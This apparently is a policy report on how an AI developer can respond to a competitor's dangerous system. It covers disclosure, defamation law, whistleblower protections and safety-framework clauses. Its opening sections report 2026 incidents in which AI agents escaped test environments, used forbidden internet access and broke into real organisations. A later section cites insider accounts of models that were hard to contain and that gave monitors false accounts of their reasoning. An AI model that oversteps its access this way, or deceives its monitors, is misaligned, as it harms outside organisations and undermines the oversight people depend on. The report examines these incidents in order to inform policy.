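In the second case, OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In July 2026, its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
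| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| By 10 August | Meta discloses a similar break-in |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |
| 18 September | Google confirms that a Gemini model hacked other companies |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Going by the dates in OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI also acknowledged there that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents had forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood how serious the team's finding was.

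Executives at other AI companies wanted more detail than the first statement gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at rival Thinking Machines. Schulman asked for a detailed transcript, and wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking and how it justified its behaviour. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said the whole industry should prepare for more such events. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also called for far more detail, and for openness about how companies use AI internally.

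Schulman's approach works well for suspicions about loss of control, which outsiders can rarely prove. Asking a precise public question requires much less proof than making an accusation and is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the competitor refuses to answer, customers and officials can draw their own conclusions.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a report that came to 23 printed pages (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI added seven points to its own statement the next day. Its full account followed on 26 August, along with a separate investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had promised further details from the start, so the executives' demands may have influenced how much it published more than whether it published.

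### Other companies search their own records

OpenAI's disclosure had its clearest effect at Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own test records on 23 July in response. It checked 141,006 runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Three organisations were affected, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

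Anthropic urged other AI companies to run similar searches and to set stricter security standards for test environments, including those of contractors. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for finding risks in new models, wanted the industry to work with government on testing standards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*.

Anthropic also praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways its own incidents looked better. For example, it had found them itself, and its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake instead of breaking out. These differences are real, but the comparison was premature. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search in August turned up a fourth case, from January. A developer that has just found a fault in its own systems should be slow to claim that a rival's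 is worse.

More cases soon came out. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta said that one of its models, told to attack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one whose website used the same name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to a configuration error by the same testing contractor, Irregular.

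Google was the last to disclose. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May and that Google confirmed this only after the newspaper contacted it. Google argued that the model's behaviour did not count as misalignment because it had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

Accounts differ on when Google knew. According to the Chinese summary, Irregular told Google in May, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July. If Google did know in May, an early public notice, unlike a private warning to one company, could have prompted the others to check their records two months sooner.

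Disclosure also led to government involvement. On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident, according to MeriTalk. In October Anthropic told officials that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The White House's AI task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force named no penalties.

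Disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. After Anthropic's July announcement, members of Congress called in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office for hearings and an investigation into the company's "culpability". Google avoided such attention for seven more weeks by keeping quiet. A developer that wants its competitors to be open should therefore credit voluntary disclosures, even while asking for more detail.

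### What short sellers show about credibility

One AI company did not formally accuse another of deploying an unsafe system in either case, so there is little direct evidence about what would happen if one did. Short sellers offer a comparison from finance. They borrow a company's shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Some then publish accusations against the company, and they profit if investors believe them.

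In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, examined 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large companies published under pseudonyms between 2010 and 2017. He found that share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply. Investors trusted pseudonyms that seemed to have a good record, and authors who lost that trust could switch to a new name.

A rebound doesn't prove that an accusation was false, since investors make mistakes in both directions. But the pattern suggests that an accuser's good record is a reason to believe them only if they couldn't easily abandon a bad one.

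Some short sellers have been right. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of filming a truck rolling downhill to make it look as if it worked. Hindenburg published under its own name and disclosed that it had bet against Nikola, and anyone could check the slope of the road. Nikola replied that it had never claimed the truck was moving under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

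A developer that speaks openly puts its reputation at risk, as the short seller Hindenburg did, which makes its warning more credible. It gives up that advantage if it briefs journalists anonymously. A developer may also gain more from a false accusation than a short seller does, because customers who switch to its product may stay after the truth comes out.

### Defamation and false advertising

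The competitor could sue for defamation. Under US law, it would have to show that the developer published a false statement of fact that damaged the competitor's reputation. A court would probably treat a leading AI company as a public figure in a dispute about safety, in which case the competitor would also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calling the statement an opinion gives little protection if it implies false facts.

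*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how the actual malice standard protects honest mistakes. *Consumer Reports* had written that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found this false because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because Bose had not proved actual malice.

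A developer could lose that protection because of its internal messages. If an engineer wrote before publication that the test was unreliable and the developer published anyway, the competitor could cite the message as evidence of recklessness. English law is harder on the speaker, who generally has to prove that the statement is true or rely on another defence, such as public interest. However, a company that sues under English law must show serious financial loss.

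The Lanham Act, a US federal law, is a bigger risk for a developer than for a journalist. It lets a company sue over false or misleading factual claims about its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The competitor has to show that the claim could mislead customers, affect what they buy and harm its business, but it doesn't have to show that the developer knew the claim was false. A court can order the developer to stop making the claim, hand over profits and pay up to three times the damages.

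Claims about test results need particular care. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. OpenAI would have had this problem if it had advertised the misgraded jailbreak scores from its 2025 test of Claude.

Courts give more freedom to research than to advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that favoured a rival's drug and was based on data the rival had paid for. A federal appeals court rejected the false advertising claim. It held that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not grounds for such a claim if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and the data are not fraudulent. The developer is therefore safer publishing its full results in a technical paper than calling the competitor's model unsafe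 in a sales presentation.

### What a responsible statement contains

If the developer has found that the competitor's model gives instructions for making a chemical weapon, and the competitor has refused to act, the public statement should give the model version, the date of the test, the number of attempts and the method of grading. It might report, for example, that the competitor's model gave dangerous answers to 46 of 200 requests and the developer's own model to 9. It should also name the outside laboratory that repeated the test, include the competitor's reply and list what the developer could not check.

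Near the top of the warning, the developer should disclose that it sells a rival product and say whether it owns shares in the competitor, supplies it, or has had similar failures. The disclosure can be short. For example, the Platformer columnist who covered the Hugging Face incident opened by telling readers about a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

The statement should leave out the prompts, the model's answers and anything else that would help someone repeat the attack. The outside laboratory and officials can hold the full record. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from that record, so that they can confirm later that nobody has altered it. If the danger is accidental harm, the statement should tell users which feature to avoid. If the competitor fixes the flaw, the developer should say so as prominently as it announced the problem.

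## What can employees do if they know of the danger?

Employees can often report a dangerous system to officials, but the law gives them far less protection if they tell a journalist or a rival company. Employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether the competitor switched off its monitoring or how its agents behave when used internally.

The law treats three kinds of employee differently.

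| Person | What they can disclose, and to whom | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the competitor | Suspected violations of law, and sometimes serious dangers, to officials | Losing a job and shares in the company |
| A former employee of the competitor who now works for the developer | Suspected violations of law, in confidence, to officials or a lawyer; no trade secrets to the developer | A lawsuit by the competitor against both the person and the developer |
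| An employee of the developer who thinks it should speak up | The concern itself to the developer's managers; suspected violations by the competitor to officials | Retaliation by the developer, because some protections cover only reports about one's own employer |

### What AI employees have done so far

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

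That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks the employees feared came from legal conduct. The employees asked companies to lift these restrictions for concerns about risk, set up anonymous reporting channels, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

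In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation, and other employees will notice.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on a debate inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

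OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

These warnings concerned the sources' own companies, whereas in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, AI employees asked for help slowing the whole industry. But the sources were anonymous and the article named no model or test, so a competitor could not use it to show that a particular system was unsafe. An official with access to the companies could check the claims.

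### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a large company's failure to follow its own safety framework. It also protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report some dangers that break no law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this group probably includes most safety staff, but the wording is vague and a court may have to decide who is covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

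SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law's text, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't list journalists or other companies. It therefore doesn't protect an engineer at the competitor who sends evidence to the developer, even if it would have protected the same disclosure to the Attorney General.

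The danger must also meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition covers the development and internal use of a model, so it could apply to unreleased systems like those Mills described. But it leaves out two important kinds of harm:

- **Cyberattacks that a person directs**, however large. A safety engineer at Anthropic could not have used this clause to report that attackers might exploit the Fable 5 jailbreak.
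- **Deaths that happen separately.** If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would probably not count as a single incident.

In either case, the employee would need to identify a broken law.

An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This makes it harder to fire a whistleblower on a pretext. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.

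SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to find flaws in their models by attacking them. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff either, but California's general whistleblower law stops a new employer from punishing someone for a protected report made in an earlier job.

The developer's own employees have weaker protection when they report a competitor, because the clause on catastrophic danger applies only to the activities of the company they work for. If they suspect the competitor of breaking a law, they may be able to rely on the general law, which a California appeals court held can protect reports about third parties (*McVeigh v. Recology*, 2013). The general law does not protect an employee who reports a system that is dangerous but legal.

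New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But it too concerns the conduct of the person's own employer.

### The bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who, before the July 2026 incident, warned officials that a model might break out of its test environment. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected the employee.

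The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by August, and Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

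Two other proposals overlap with it. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a much broader AI law, includes a section against retaliation. In October three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That bill could help someone who knows that a chatbot company misled parents about safety, a case that SB 53 mostly doesn't cover.

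### What Europe offers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also applies to information about another organisation that the whistleblower dealt with through work, so a developer's employee who tested the competitor's model under a contract between the two companies might be protected.

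An employee's report has to concern an actual or likely breach of the law, but the Directive sets no minimum number of deaths. A company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. Insiders can write anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the Office through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law may not stop their employer from firing them.

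The Directive also protects some people who go public. They generally qualify if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully block the disclosures that SB 53 protects. US securities regulators also punish companies for agreements that stop people from contacting the regulators. SEC (2024) counted 11 cases against companies and individuals for impeding whistleblowers in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But an employee who can't afford a lawyer may obey an unenforceable clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements as a deterrent to current and former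 staff.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law, disclosures to a competitor, or breaking into a system to get evidence.

For example, an engineer at the competitor who believes it has broken its safety framework can explain its secret monitoring system to the Attorney General. A former employee of the competitor who now works for the developer can do the same, but can't explain the system to new colleagues. That person can use general skills and published information at work, but the developer should still keep them off the team that tests the competitor's system. Otherwise, the competitor could claim that its secrets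 had guided the tests.

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The SEC pays people for useful reports. Congress created the programme in 2010, too late for Harry Markopolos, who had reported Madoff's fraud as an employee of a rival firm. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

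A whistleblower gets between 10% and 30% of what the company pays, so a $10 million payment would bring an award of $1 million to $3 million. The SEC normally awards the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and the person did nothing to reduce the award, such as taking part in the misconduct. It cut eight awards in the 2025 financial year because people had waited too long to report.

People outside a company can claim an SEC whistleblower award for reporting it. MoloLamken's *Who can be compensated as an SEC whistleblower?* explains that a claim can rest on a person's own analysis of public data if the analysis reveals something important that wasn't already evident. An engineer at the developer could therefore claim an award for exposing fraud at the competitor, although special rules apply to some people, such as company directors. The developer could not claim one, because companies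 are ineligible (National Law Review, *Who Is An Eligible SEC Whistleblower?*, 2017).

The order of reporting matters too. Someone who first reports inside a company has 120 days to report the same information to the SEC. In May 2026 an appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay an award to a woman who had only complained internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). Judge Rogers (2026) describes how the SEC also refused an award to someone who had gone to the news media first, even though the information had led to a successful case.

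Most claims for SEC whistleblower awards fail. In the 2025 financial year the SEC made 48 awards and turned down 275 people, so about 15% of those who received a final decision got an award. It received about 27,000 tips that year, though two people sent about 12,000 of them.

Total SEC whistleblower awards have also fallen sharply, from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. They rose to $88 million in roughly the first ten months of the 2026 financial year, but nearly 90% of that went to three people.

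An AI employee can use the programme only if the company may have broken securities law, for instance by telling investors that it monitors all its agents when it doesn't. This route matters more at Anthropic since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The programme doesn't help employees whose company has been honest with investors about a dangerous model.

### Would rewards work for AI?

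A direct copy of the SEC's programme would work badly for AI safety. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never meet the SEC's requirement that fines exceed $1 million. Even without that requirement, the largest award for a single violation would be $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, and an award matching that amount would require a fine of at least $6.7 million.

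A bigger problem is that an employee might collect a large award by waiting until people are hurt. Warning officials early enough to prevent a disaster may leave them with no harm to punish and no fine to share. The SEC reduces awards for delay, but that helps only if officials can tell when the employee first knew of the danger.

A better programme would pay a fixed amount for proof that a company broke a safety commitment or lied to officials, whether or not anyone was harmed. Suppose officials receive 1,000 tips, spend $5,000 checking each one, and pay $1 million for each of the 20 they confirm. The programme would cost $25 million, and would break even if it lowered the chance of a disaster costing $1 billion by 2.5 percentage points.

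Predictions of future harm are a poor basis for rewards, because officials might have to wait years to learn who was right, and a good safeguard could make a correct warning look wrong. Protection from retaliation matters more for people who make such predictions. Congress could provide it now, without first deciding how to measure the value of a prevented disaster.

### When a competitor's employee contacts the developer

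Suppose an engineer at the competitor messages a researcher at the developer to say that the competitor's agents ran without monitoring for two weeks and that the engineer has the logs. If the researcher asks for the logs, the developer could be liable, because US trade-secret law treats persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy as an improper way to get information.

The developer should prepare its staff for this in advance:

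1. **Don't ask for details.** The researcher should reply that the developer can't accept confidential material, and pass the message to the developer's lawyers and nobody else.
2. **Point to independent help.** The reply should suggest that the engineer talk to a lawyer who doesn't work for the developer, and list official channels such as California's Attorney General and the EU AI Office.
3. **Offer nothing in return.** The developer should not mention money, a job or help with legal costs. If the engineer later applies for a job, recruiters should not ask about the disclosure.
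4. **Seal anything that arrives.** If the engineer has already sent the logs, staff should not read, copy or delete them. The lawyers should restrict access and decide how to return them without exposing the sender or destroying evidence.

If lives are in immediate danger, the reply should urge the engineer to contact the authorities at once. The developer's lawyers can also alert officials, but should protect the engineer's identity as far as they can.

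The developer can still test the competitor's public system, using staff who haven't seen the message and keeping a record of why they chose each test. It should not design tests around the engineer's information, because the competitor could then challenge the results even if they were correct.

The dispute between Waymo and Uber shows how expensive a mistake involving a rival's files can be. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, alleged that an engineer had taken about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. The engineer later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. That case concerned commercial technology, but a developer that received safety records would also have to explain why it had them.

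The developer can support whistleblowers more safely through measures that don't target one competitor. It can back the bills in Congress, drop restrictive agreements with its own former staff, and donate to an independent legal fund that also helps people who report the developer itself.

The developer can also make it easier for its own employees to speak up. SB 53 requires large AI companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to senior management. The developer could open that channel to all staff and contractors, and accept concerns about competitors' systems as well as its own. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to stay silent about a rival's model would hear back within a month, and could still go to officials.

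## Should it keep competing, and may it lower its own safeguards?

A developer can keep selling its own system while warning others about the competitor's, and it often has good reason to. But weakening its own safeguards because the competitor's are weaker would, in most cases, add to the danger. Several companies have reserved the right to do this, reasoning that the danger exists anyway.

### The case for staying at the frontier

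Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company with some of the most capable models could make the whole industry safer. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, so rivals have a reason to match them. Amodei asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

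A developer that falls behind would lose much of this influence. Fewer leading researchers would want to work there, and officials would have less reason to ask its advice on technical standards. It would also study weaker models and could miss dangers that appear only in stronger ones. Amodei concedes that setting an example still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead.

Competing can also protect users directly. Suppose a fault in the competitor's chatbot seriously injures 5 users per million each year, and a similar fault in the developer's injures 1 per million. If 20 million people switch to the developer's product, about 80 fewer are injured each year. The developer can do this without the consent of the competitor or a regulator. But attackers will stay with whichever system helps them most, and a safer product doesn't contain agents that the competitor runs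 internally.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If every careful company withdrew, the careless ones would gain market share and political influence.

The main drawback is that a leading company also speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges this but believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. His evidence about recruits, however, is his own account of his company. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and concludes that regulation has to change those incentives. Karpf also points out that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market. A developer with that much to gain from leading should be wary of any argument that safety requires it to stay ahead.

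The argument also holds only while the developer is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead, so if it weakens its safeguards to stay ahead, it loses its reason for competing.

### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses were the most explicit.

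| Framework | When the company may lower its safeguards | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help with defence | To act only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | When another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate |
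| OpenAI, April 2025 | When another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | To meet the five conditions below |

Anthropic's clause became much easier to use between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version was for an imminent disaster and would have involved officials before Anthropic acted. The 2024 version could apply to an ordinary rival with weaker safeguards, even if that rival was only forecast to pass the threshold soon. Anthropic justified this by saying that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

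The duty to lobby the US government was a meaningful addition because it committed Anthropic to seeking a rule that would also bind the competitor. But Anthropic could lower its safeguards whether or not the government responded, and it would then have been adding to a total risk that it was telling officials was unacceptable.

Google DeepMind's wording moved in the other direction. Its first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still described some protections as effective for society only if all relevant companies provide them. It also kept a narrower exception that lets it protect a model's weights less strictly if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

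Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, the framework could allow two companies to release equally dangerous models without either crossing the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other company's model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools more generally, which may include competitors' models.

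Amodei hopes competitors will imitate a leading company's strict rules, but they can also imitate its exceptions, and these clauses are some evidence that they do. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and the other five companies had published their own by the following April. They may not have copied Anthropic, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks at the time.

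### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most demanding clause. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It applies to "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing dangers, and to "Critical" ones, which create new kinds of danger. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in one of these areas only if it meets all of the following conditions:

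1. **It has rigorously confirmed the situation.** OpenAI must establish that another developer has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards. Outsiders can rarely see all of a competitor's safeguards, so this should be hard to satisfy.
2. **The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.** "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully". If a disaster would kill 5,000 people, raising its yearly probability from 4% to 4.2% adds an average of 10 deaths a year.
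3. **It publicly acknowledges the change.** The clause sets no deadline for this and does not specify how much detail to give.
4. **Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.** OpenAI includes this condition specifically to avoid a race to the bottom.
5. **It shares information to validate that claim.** The clause does not specify who should receive the information, or require an outside evaluator to check it.

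OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the conditions are met by accepting or rejecting a recommendation from an internal safety group, and a board committee provides oversight. The new clause covers Critical capabilities, but its conditions are stricter than Fortune's (2025) summary suggests. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium".

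Under another part of the framework, the safety group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept weaker ones for a new OpenAI model from the start. Because OpenAI would not be lowering an existing requirement, it might decide that the five conditions don't apply, and the public might never learn that the group had accepted weaker safeguards.

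### Has a company used one of these clauses?

No company appears to have publicly announced lowering its safeguards under such a clause. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because only OpenAI clearly promised to announce the change itself. A company can also consider a competitor's model when deciding what counts as dangerous, as Meta's definition allows, and then it has no change to announce.

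The policies have changed since. Anthropic's promise to delay some models now depends, under its 2026 policy, on how close its competitors are. OpenAI was still using its 2025 framework in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened its safeguards in response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the framework would change, but did not mention the clause on competitors.

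OpenAI must also comply with its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official safety framework under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards, regardless of what competitors do. Lowering safeguards under the older framework could therefore put OpenAI in breach of the newer one, which California can enforce with fines. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the protection depends on its judgement.

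### When would misuse risk stay the same?

The theory behind these clauses is most plausible for misuse. Even then, if the two models are equally capable, total risk stays the same only when all three of Williams and colleagues' conditions about attackers hold.

**Awareness.** Attackers must know that the competitor's system will help them. Many may use the best-known product instead. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use AI for a serious cyberattack, and 800 of them choose the competitor's system, which blocks half. The other 200 use the developer's, which blocks 99%. In total, 402 attackers get help. If the developer lowers its block rate to 51%, just above the competitor's, the total rises to 498, a 24% increase. The total would have stayed the same only if the 200 had already been using the competitor's system or would have moved there once blocked.

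Attackers must be able to switch systems easily. Switching between two chatbots usually takes minutes, but moving from a hosted chatbot to a model with public weights may be harder because it requires suitable hardware and some technical skill.

Attackers must gain nothing from using both systems together. Suppose an attack has two independent steps. The competitor's model succeeds at the first step 50% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while the developer's model succeeds at the first 10% of the time and at the second 50% of the time. An attacker with either model alone completes both steps 5% of the time, but an attacker who can use the better model for each step succeeds 25% of the time. Neither company would see this by comparing the two models' overall scores.

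A company planning to lower its safeguards would need evidence for each of the three.

### Why accidents and loss of control are different

For accidents, the number of people exposed is what counts. If the two chatbots from earlier each have 100 million users, the competitor's injures 500 people a year and the developer's injures 100, for a total of 600. If the developer relaxes its safeguards until its chatbot causes 4 injuries per million users a year, its product is still safer than the competitor's, but the total rises to 900. The 300 additional victims were not using the competitor's system, so its faults do not excuse their injuries.

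OpenAI's clause does not cover most accidents of this kind, because its framework is limited to severe harm in the three areas. One of these is AI that improves itself, which OpenAI treats as a danger partly because people could lose control of it.

Each additional system is another chance for loss of control to cause a disaster. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1.99%. The combined chance would stay at 1% only if the two systems always failed together.

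The developer should compare the risk under lowered safeguards with the risk under its own stricter ones. If the stricter safeguards keep its system's risk at 0.1% while the competitor's is 1%, the combined risk is about 1.1%. Lowering them until its own risk is 0.9% raises the total to about 1.9%. The developer would still be "more protective" than the competitor, as OpenAI's fourth condition requires, but it would fail the second condition because it would have increased the total risk by more than 70%.

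### How small increases add up

A company can correctly assess how much risk it adds and still contribute to a large increase in total risk. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Each company compares the risk with the level just before its own decision, which already includes everyone else's earlier increases.

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2%, and five companies in turn lower their safeguards. Each raises the current risk by 10% and calls the increase small.

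| Decision | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 2.20% | 10% |
| Second company | 2.42% | 21% |
| Third company | 2.66% | 33% |
| Fourth company | 2.93% | 46% |
| Fifth company | 3.22% | 61% |

No company has raised the risk by more than 10%, but together they have raised it by 61%. A single company could cause the same increase by updating its own policy five times, raising the risk by 10% each time.

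A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the five companies agreed that the risk could never exceed the starting level by more than 10%, each could add only about 1.9%. OpenAI's clause on competitors uses a moving baseline, but the company already uses a fixed one for some capabilities. For example, it asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021.

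### Does staying "more protective" prevent a race to the bottom?

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's would prevent one kind of race, in which companies take turns undercutting each other, if every company kept the same promise and could measure safeguards accurately. The company with the weakest safeguards could never use the clause to lower them, because no other company's would be weaker.

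But the promise still lets the least careful company determine how far the others can lower their safeguards. If the competitor blocks 50% of attacks, the developer 99% and a third company 95%, the promise alone would allow the developer and the third company to drop to 51%. If the competitor then dropped to 30%, they could drop to 31%. Only the separate rule against a meaningful increase in risk would stop them, and that rule depends on how each company interprets "meaningful".

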